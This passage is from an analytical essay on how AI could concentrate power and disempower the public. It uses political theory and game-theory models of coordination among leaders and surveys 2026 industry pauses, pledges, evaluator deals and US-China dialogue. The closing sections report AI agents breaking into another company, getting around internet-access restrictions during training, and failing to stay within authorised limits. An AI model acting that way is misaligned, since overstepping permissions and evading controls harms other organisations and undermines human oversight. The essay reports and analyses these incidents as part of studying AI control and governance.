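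In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a leader's response to a threat of revolution depends partly on where the leader's money comes from. Leaders who can live on oil or foreign aid tend to suppress things that help rebels organise, such as free assembly and a free press. Those who need their citizens' work tend to calm people by giving them more public goods.

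The comparison with oil has limits in both directions. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has stayed one. That's encouraging for countries with strong institutions, although Norway's government still taxes its citizens' work and has to keep them productive. But even oil-rich rulers have needed people. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike and output collapsed. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the monarchy fell. A ruler whose oil wells and army both ran on AI wouldn't have faced a strike or an army that refused to take his side.

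AI revenue might also give power to someone other than the government. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, AI companies provide most of the American government's tax revenue by 2032. The government still can't ignore its main taxpayers, but these are now a few companies that can threaten to leave or slow down, which gives them the influence that millions of workers used to have.

### Why almost everyone might fail to stop it

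Hadshar discussed an obvious objection to her own view in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025. Almost everyone, including many of today's elites and people at AI companies that aren't in the lead, would lose if a tiny group ended up running the world, so they should all want to prevent it. The objection extends Greenblatt's argument about directors protecting their votes to nearly the whole population.

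She thinks courts, elections and legislatures may fail partly because they developed over centuries to restrain people who worked at human speed, and AI could change the situation faster than they can respond. People may also not notice a permanent shift in power. AI companies and governments reveal little by default about their systems' capabilities, their private deals or who gets to use the computing power, so such a shift might look much like ordinary corruption. This is the problem of recognising a breach in Weingast's game. War and unemployment would also compete for people's attention.

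Getting richer could weaken the self-interested motive to keep humans in control. An investor's wealth can grow while her share of the economy shrinks, as happened to many British landowners. Hadshar expects many current elites to accept such gains, and someone who looks only at her bank balance will think things are going well.

An investor who sees the danger can help organise resistance, which works only if many others join, or she can side with whoever seems likely to win. The second option protects her without anyone else's cooperation, so self-interest among the powerful may speed up a concentration of power as easily as stop it. Hadshar also worries that warnings could backfire by leading people to grab power because they think everyone else is about to.

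Qureshi doubted that Americans would ever let anyone take away political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar doesn't expect them to lose the vote. She imagines small groups within the parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI systems from big technology companies. In her scenario, nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments, and voters are happy because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people hear about them.

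In this story, votes still secure an income, so the selectorate model's large coalition still protects voters financially. But they lose all influence over the decisions that might later threaten that income. In Bales's terms, they suffer domination without incapacitation, at least as long as the oligarchs allow elections to matter.

Hadshar supports this with scenarios and historical comparisons rather than data. She thinks that extreme concentration is likely enough to be very worrying but far from certain, and that ordinary regulation might be enough.

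### Lawyers with nothing to lose

Resistance also needs people who can organise it, and AI may create many of them. The social scientist Peter Turchin argues that discontented masses need "counter-elites" to make a revolution. These are educated, ambitious people who have broken with the system and can turn discontent into an organised movement. He contrasts workers with horses, which could do nothing when engines cut the number of working horses in America from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960.

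Earlier automation mainly hurt people without degrees, and Turchin says they have been reduced to voting for populists. AI threatens professionals, who have the skills and contacts to challenge a government. He is most concerned about lawyers, whose profession produced Robespierre, Lenin and Castro as well as Lincoln and Gandhi. The number of lawyers per 1,000 people in the United States rose from 1.5 in 1970 to 4 in 2010. About a quarter of the starting salaries that new law graduates reported were around $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many graduates owed $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work.

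Turchin expects this to cause a severe shock over roughly a decade. In past societies, the usual result was revolution or civil war. His examples raise the same doubt as those about fallen dynasties, because countries that produced too many lawyers but avoided upheaval attract less attention. When a reader pointed out that America doesn't have an unusually large number of young people, who are the most likely to revolt, Turchin agreed but said that a large youth population wasn't the most important cause.

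Like Jedlička, Turchin gives a reason to expect organised opposition before AI has replaced everybody. If unemployed lawyers start a movement while the police and army still consist of people, officers and soldiers may refuse to crush it, as the Iranian army eventually did. An equally well-organised movement may have no effect if it starts ten years after the army has automated. But a frightened government might respond to early protests by automating its police sooner.

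### Remedies that have to outlast people's leverage

A reform that depends on rulers needing the public will fail when they stop needing it, unless something else keeps it in place.

**Wide ownership of capital** would give people an income after their wages disappeared. Russia tried to create it in 1992 by giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up with the most valuable companies, some of which they bought in rigged auctions a few years later. A government could prevent this by banning the sale of shares, but then it would also have the power to change the terms of ownership.

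Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore the full amount, though later dividends have often fallen short of it. In Weingast's terms, a universal dividend has the advantage that everyone notices a cut on the same day. Alaskans could respond to the cut because their votes still counted. Owners with no other leverage would have to hope that courts and police kept enforcing their claims.

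**A tax on AI use** would replace some of the revenue that governments now get from taxing wages. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and companies already bill for. With a 10% tax, a customer's $1 of AI use would bring the government 10 cents. Only final consumers would pay, not businesses buying AI from one another, and the money would go to the country where people used the AI rather than the one where the model ran. Cloud companies would check the bills. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose all incentive to do so.

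Passing the tax early would help to fund public services, but it doesn't give a government a lasting reason to provide them. A government funded by taxes on AI use is in much the same position as one funded by oil. Taxing consumers doesn't give it a financial reason to keep them well off either, because it gets back only a fraction of what it gives them. If it gives someone $100 and she spends it all on AI with a 10% tax, it gets back about $9, so it would save about $91 by not paying her. Carvalho adds that rich families may have robots make what they need at home, in which case there would be no sale to tax.

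**AI representatives for citizens** would address the coordination problem. Each person could have a system that reads new laws and contracts for her, warns her about a loss of rights, and finds out who else is willing to act. That could help groups like A and B agree that a breach had occurred and resist on the same day. Greenblatt's proposal to give other companies deep access to the leading models would make such systems easier to build.

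But whoever supplies a representative can bias it or switch it off. In Hadshar's scenario, two AI companies want to merge, and most people's personal advisers are weaker versions of those companies' models. The advisers argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest. Hadshar would also give legislators, judges and investigative journalists the best AI available, so that the executive isn't alone in having it. Even an honest representative can only help people use the leverage they still have; it can't give them the power to strike or mutiny.

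Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators at random, the way juries are chosen. This would make it harder for AI companies to pick the candidates, but the legislators' decisions would still have no force if the executive could ignore them.

**AI that obeys the law** comes closer to replacing the protection people would lose. Hadshar and her colleagues want developers to train systems to refuse illegal orders, including orders to help with a coup, and independent auditors to check for secret loyalties. A robot soldier that refused to fire on a lawful protest would provide some of the protection that human soldiers have provided by refusing. That protection would last even if nobody needed the protesters' work or taxes, but only as long as nobody could retrain the robot to obey such orders.

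One way to guard against a single leader is to require several officials to approve any change, so that she needs more supporters. In the selectorate example, however, she builds the water supply only if she needs more than 100 people. If ten officials have to agree instead of one, she can't rule alone, but she can still buy their support for 14 units and leave the other 990 people without water. A committee of generals and executives would therefore be too small. Also requiring approval from a freely elected legislature would give ordinary voters a share in the decision.

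## Can the few people in charge act together against a shared loss?

A committee that must approve every important change might use that power to divide the benefits among its members. But people who can make deals with each other could also agree to keep AI systems under human control. If any company or country that holds back alone loses out to competitors, the people in charge may need such an agreement to stay in charge.

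The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups find it easier to cooperate than large ones. People pay for something that benefits a whole group only if their own share of the benefit is worth more than it costs them. Suppose a service that inspects AI systems costs 10 units a year and is worth 30 to the whole industry. With two equal companies, each gets 15, so either would pay for the service alone. With 20 equal companies, each gets 1.5, so none would pay unless others did too. A large group can still succeed if one member gets enough of the benefit. A company that got half of it would pay for the inspections even if the other 19 used them for free.

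Members of a small group also notice when somebody stops contributing. Olson thought large groups usually have to reward or punish each member separately. For example, a farmers' association might sell cheap insurance only to its members.

Keeping institutions under human control is harder than paying for inspections. One company can pay for everyone's inspections, but its refusal to hand control to AI doesn't stop its rivals from doing so.

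In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson still expects that having so few people in charge will help them act together. The United States, China and a few companies lead in AI, and he thinks a few dozen people control these countries and companies. Because these people will deal with each other repeatedly, he thinks they are very likely in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A single round of this game is a collective action problem for two players. Repetition can change the result because a player who cheats has to deal with the other player again.

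### Twenty leaders who meet every year

In the example of the twenty leaders, a leader who alone hands his institution over to AI gains 4 units, and each leader loses 20 if they all do it. Suppose they now face this choice every year and can take control back whenever they like. Each announces that he will keep humans in charge as long as everyone else does, but will hand control to AI every year after the first breach.

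Let δ be how much a leader cares about next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.7, a unit next year is worth 0.7 units to him now. A breach brings him 4 units in the first year and costs him 20 in every later year, so he keeps his word if

4 ≤ 20 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …)

The sum in brackets equals δ/(1 − δ), and the condition simplifies to δ ≥ 4/24, or 1/6. A leader who cares about next year at least a sixth as much as this year has a selfish reason to keep his word, so nobody has to enforce the deal. The threat is also believable, because handing over is the other leaders' best choice once they expect everyone to do it.

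Secrecy makes the deal more fragile. If a breach goes unnoticed for *k* years, the leader gains 4 units a year before his losses begin, and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 1/6.

| Years before the others respond | Smallest δ at which a leader keeps his word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.84 |

A leader with a discount factor (δ) of 0.7 keeps his word if the others would respond to a breach within five years, but breaks it if they would need six. Each of the others loses about 1.3 units a year to a hidden breach, so they would probably know something was wrong without knowing who had done it. Leaders who are insecure in office are harder to restrain. A minister with an even chance of losing office each year may have a δ of about 0.5, and he will cheat if he can hide it for three years.

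Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each leader expects the other 19 to hand over every year, handing over is still his best choice, and they all lose 20 units a year. The same selfish leaders could end up with either result, depending on what they expect of each other. So self-interest can maintain a deal, but the leaders first have to agree on what counts as a handover and how they will respond to one.

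The arithmetic also changes if a short head start can become permanent. Suppose a leader who breaks the deal might get so far ahead that nobody can punish him, which would be worth 100 units a year to him from then on. If he fails, he loses 20 a year as before. When his chance of success is above one in six, he gains on average in every future year, so breaking the deal is in his interest however patient he is. Companies and governments have some reason to see AI this way, since AI that speeds up AI research might turn a small lead into a lasting one.

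An irreversible loss of control causes a different problem. Suppose everybody knows that after year ten nobody will be able to overrule the AI systems. The leaders can't punish a breach in year ten, so all of them hand over control that year. Since the deal will fail in year ten anyway, they have no reason to keep it in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If they don't know the date, the deal can survive, but they will give the future less weight because any year could be the last. A mistake is also much more serious if the leaders can't take back control and return to the deal.

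### Why a good deal might still fail

Krueger pointed out to Davidson that even when everyone would gain from cooperating, they still have to divide the gains, and there is usually no clearly correct way to do it. Suppose two countries would end an unrestrained AI race with 40 and 20 units of power, but would have 100 between them if both held back. They could split the extra 40 units equally, which gives them 60 and 40. They could divide all 100 in proportion to their race outcomes, which gives them about 67 and 33, or they could take 50 each. Both countries prefer any of these splits to the race, but each has a reason to hold out for the one that gives it the most.

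AI negotiators could quickly find many such splits, but there is no fact about which one is right. Countries have sometimes settled on a simple ratio. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships to a ratio of 5:5:3. The ratio lasted for over a decade, but many Japanese officers resented it, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

Checking whether another country is keeping its word may be even harder. In Davidson's story, both countries fear losing secrets, so neither lets the other's AI inspect its training data and code. As a result, they can't agree to train a system together.

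Arms inspectors have managed with less access than this. After a 1987 treaty banned certain missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years checking what left a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They didn't need the missiles' blueprints. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre or measure how much electricity it uses. They would learn how much AI a country was running, but not whether anybody could still overrule it. To test that, they could ask an official to order a system to stop and see whether it did, though a government might stage the test with a system it didn't rely on.

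The repeated game suggests that inspections needn't be perfect or immediate. At a δ of 0.7, it is enough for the others to respond to a breach within five years. But if a six-month lead could become permanent, the inspectors would have to be much faster.

Once inspectors find a breach, someone has to enforce the rules. Governments can do this with companies in their own countries, which is one reason Davidson expects coordination not to be too hard, but no higher authority can do it with governments. He suggests that a really strong commitment between countries might require them to hand all military power to AI, and that people would be wary of doing this. It would also defeat the purpose of coordinating, which is to keep humans in control.

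The twenty leaders manage without an enforcer by threatening to hand over control themselves, which is what they all want to avoid. Real governments would probably prefer a milder punishment, such as refusing to sell chips to the offender. They could carry out that threat without giving up control, so others might find it easier to believe.

Hatred can prevent a deal that would benefit everyone. Davidson compares the problem to the Israeli-Palestinian and Russia-Ukraine conflicts, in which people reject apparently good compromises because they think the other side has a terrible ideology or has done terrible things. He admits that AI may not help much if stubbornness and pride are the obstacles to coordination. However, the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms treaties while each considered the other's system evil.

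A deal may also have to satisfy more people than the few dozen Davidson starts from. His most detailed story of how humans lose control has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of businesses that adapt the companies' models, so hundreds of senior staff, officials and owners would have some say. Democratic checks and balances make agreement harder, because a president who signs a deal may not be able to get it through the legislature.

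In the repeated game, adding leaders hardly changes how patient they have to be. If a handover still does 20 units of damage in total and there are 100 leaders instead of 20, the minimum δ rises only from 0.17 to 0.19. Accidents are a bigger problem. If each leader has a 1% chance of carelessly breaking the rules in any year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 18% with 20 leaders and 63% with 100. The leaders would have to forgive small breaches to keep the deal going. But gradual disempowerment consists of small breaches, so a deal that tolerates them might let it continue.

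Davidson thinks power will probably be more concentrated than in his story, which would make coordination easier. If he is right, the resulting agreement may protect only the few people who make it.

### A pact between enemies

Political sociologists have studied how rival leaders learn to act together. In *Democratic Transitions and Democratic Breakdowns*, Higley and Burton describe a cohesive elite as one whose members accept unwritten limits on how they fight and have reliable access to one another and to the main decision-makers. A member who loses a policy argument doesn't expect to go to prison for it. She can accept the defeat because she expects to win on other questions that matter more to her.

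In a divided elite, members fear losing everything if a rival gets the upper hand. Jailing or killing the rival may then be their most rational choice. The head of an AI company who expects the winner of the race to take everything is in a similar position, though her options are less violent. She may hand decisions to AI mainly because she fears what her rivals will do with a lead.

Higley and Burton think that most national elites start out divided and stay that way, even as their countries grow richer. One way to end the division is an "elite settlement", which *Elite Settlements* (Burton and Higley, 1987) defines as a broad compromise between factions that were previously at war. The paper's four examples are England in 1688–89, Sweden in 1809, Colombia in 1957–58 and Venezuela in 1958.

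Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives had been killing each other since 1948, mostly in the countryside, in a conflict called La Violencia. About 200,000 people died. In 1953 General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla overthrew the Conservative president, Laureano Gómez, who went into exile in Spain. Many politicians welcomed the general at first, but as he showed signs of wanting to stay, he became a threat to both parties.

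The Liberal leader, Alberto Lleras Camargo, went to Spain to see Gómez, and they signed a pact in Benidorm on 24 July 1956. Strikes and business closures brought Rojas down the following May, and the two men signed a second pact in Sitges on 20 July 1957 (the Museo Nacional de Colombia has a typed copy). Voters approved the final arrangement in a referendum. The two parties alternated the presidency every four years and divided the cabinet, the legislature and many government jobs equally. Their coalition, the National Front, lasted from 1958 to 1974, as the history *Frente Nacional* recounts.

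The arrangement dealt with several of Davidson's obstacles. An equal split avoided arguments over how much each party deserved. Everybody could see which party held the presidency, so neither could break the main promise in secret. Each party also knew it would be out of the presidency again in four years, which gave it a reason to treat the other decently. The leaders were able to make peace even though many of their followers still hated each other.

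People outside the two parties fared worse, because the rules kept other parties out of office. When Rojas ran for president in 1970 and narrowly lost to the Front's candidate, many of his supporters believed that the government had cheated him, and some later formed a guerrilla movement named after the date of the election. Chernick, in *Negotiated Settlement to Armed Conflict*, writes that the Front's governments came to depend on force to control guerrillas, labour unrest and popular protest, and that by 1982 the political system had lost much of its legitimacy. An agreement among AI companies and governments might similarly keep humans in control of AI while giving nearly all of that control to the people who signed it.

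The settlements in England and Sweden followed long and damaging struggles that nobody had won. In both countries, a crisis then frightened experienced leaders into negotiating quickly and in secret. Leaders who are slowly losing control to AI may never go through either. Profits may keep rising, and carrying on may never look much worse than it did the year before.

Higley and Burton's theory is also hard to test. They count a regime as unstable if informed people think somebody might seize power by force, so they can describe the French Third Republic as unstable even though it lasted 65 years. They wrote in the late 1980s that united elites, once formed, had lasted everywhere except possibly in the Philippines. In 1992, officers tried twice to overthrow the government of Venezuela, one of the theory's four examples. The theory is useful for understanding how enemies can make peace, but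 gives little reason to think the peace will be permanent.

### Allies who can't remove the boss

Even leaders who have agreed to share power may later try to take more than their share. Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that this danger shapes every dictatorship. A dictator needs generals, officials and party leaders to govern, but no independent court can make him keep his promises to them. His allies can protect themselves only by threatening to replace him.

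They often carry out the threat. Svolik counted the dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a regular procedure such as an election. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the dictator fell | Number |
|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 |
| A popular uprising removed him | 32 |
| He stepped down under public pressure for democracy | 30 |
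| An assassin killed him | 20 |
| A foreign power intervened | 16 |

These figures show that dictators who lost power against their will usually lost it to somebody close to them. They don't show how often dictators lose power, because Svolik left out those who died in office or retired.

This gives some support to both sides of the dispute about AI. Small groups of insiders can evidently act together, even when failure could mean death. And when one human lost power, another human normally gained it, as Greenblatt would expect. But the dictators and their allies all wanted to keep their power and still couldn't find a stable way to share it. Davidson's few dozen people may have the same problem if no court or government has authority over them.

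Each ally who considers rebelling has to guess what the others will do. Suppose an ally who stays loyal gets 5 units if the dictator survives and nothing if he falls. If she rebels, she gets 8 if the rebellion succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. She should rebel only if she thinks the chance of success is above 47%. If AI surveillance makes failed rebels easier to find and punish, so that she would lose 12 units instead of 2, that threshold rises to 68%. All the allies may want the dictator gone and still do nothing because each doubts that enough of the others will act.

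*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) finds that councils, parties and legislatures can help dictators and their allies share power. Regular meetings under fixed rules let the allies see more of what the dictator is doing and make them less likely to rebel over a false suspicion. But these institutions work only as long as the allies could overthrow him if he broke the rules.

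Suppose that governing a country takes 60% of all the power in it. A dictator who controls 30% needs allies with another 30%, but the other powerful people hold 70% and could govern without him. If AI systems loyal to him raise his share to 45%, he still needs some allies, but everyone else together has only 55%. They can refuse to work for him, but they can no longer replace him. At 60%, he doesn't need them at all. So his allies lose their best protection while he still depends on them, and they might take that dependence as a sign that they are safe.

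Svolik gave China as an example of successful power-sharing because its top party bodies had begun to meet regularly and follow formal rules in the 1980s. But in 2018 China's legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms, and in 2022 Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader. These events fit the theory if his colleagues could no longer threaten to remove him, though outsiders can't easily check whether that was the reason.

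The heads of AI companies are subject to laws that dictators aren't, so they can sign contracts with each other and sue over them. This makes an agreement between two American companies more reliable than one between a dictator and his generals. Legal enforcement helps less if the dispute is between the American and Chinese governments, or if one company becomes so powerful that its own government can't risk confronting it.

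### Pauses that needed no agreement

In 2026 several AI companies held back without waiting for their competitors. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

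Greenblatt's argument predicts this. A company whose systems break into other companies risks lawsuits and investigations whatever its rivals do, so it has a selfish reason to stop and fix the problem. Anthropic's six-week delay also didn't depend on a promise from anyone else.

But OpenAI was responding to sudden failures that it could identify once it looked. A company that gradually loses the ability to judge what its AI systems recommend may never have an incident that makes it stop. OpenAI's restraint also doesn't seem to have lasted long, since Epoch AI has already tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

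Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that this kind of restraint was enough. ETV Bharat reported in September that he had implied the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and had pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His approach works only when a danger mainly hurts the company that causes it, and when one of the twenty leaders hands over control, most of the damage falls on others.

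### Pledges and inspectors

Amodei asked for more than this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged the same day that his company would match that commitment.

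Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

Anthropic acted on its pledge fairly quickly. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the team got company laptops and office space, and Anthropic had given up the right to block METR's publications. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

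OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't provide employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. The terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, illustrate the gap between the pledge and the agreements.

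| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, data, monitoring systems and staff |
| What the company may ask to remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
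| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Both evaluators may tell readers how removed material affects their reports. METR, which also signed with OpenAI, will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

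Altman's pledge is a small test of whether rivals will match each other's restraint. OpenAI followed Anthropic within about two months, without any law requiring it to. But it seems to have done less than Altman promised. Letting in six researchers is easy compared with delaying a model, so this is a poor sign for promises that are harder to keep.

Evaluators could still help a future agreement, because they might shorten the time a company can hide a breach. At present they have little to enforce. The accord, as the Associated Press described it, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how fast a company develops AI or how many decisions it leaves to AI systems. Companies have begun to carry out only one of Amodei's three proposals, the one that a company can adopt alone.

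### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese negotiators also had candid and constructive exchanges about AI during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi met at the White House a few days later, and the two governments agreed to hold what the Americans call a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

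The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out what he expected from a summit in Shenzhen the following week. He wanted the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, though Bessent spoke of it as not yet in place.

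The Shenzhen meeting was to be the third between Trump and Xi in 2026, and The Straits Times expected a fourth in December. That is roughly the repeated contact Davidson has in mind. Bessent's stated aim of keeping humans in command is also unusually close to what an agreement against handovers would need.

So far, though, the two governments have chosen steps that require them to give up little. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead in AI. If he thinks that lead could become permanent, he is in the position of the leader who gains by breaking a deal, no matter how patient he is. An incident channel doesn't require him to give up any of the lead. A warning about an AI system that has escaped its operators would help both countries even if neither trusts the other, but a limit on handovers would work only if each believed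 the other was keeping to it.
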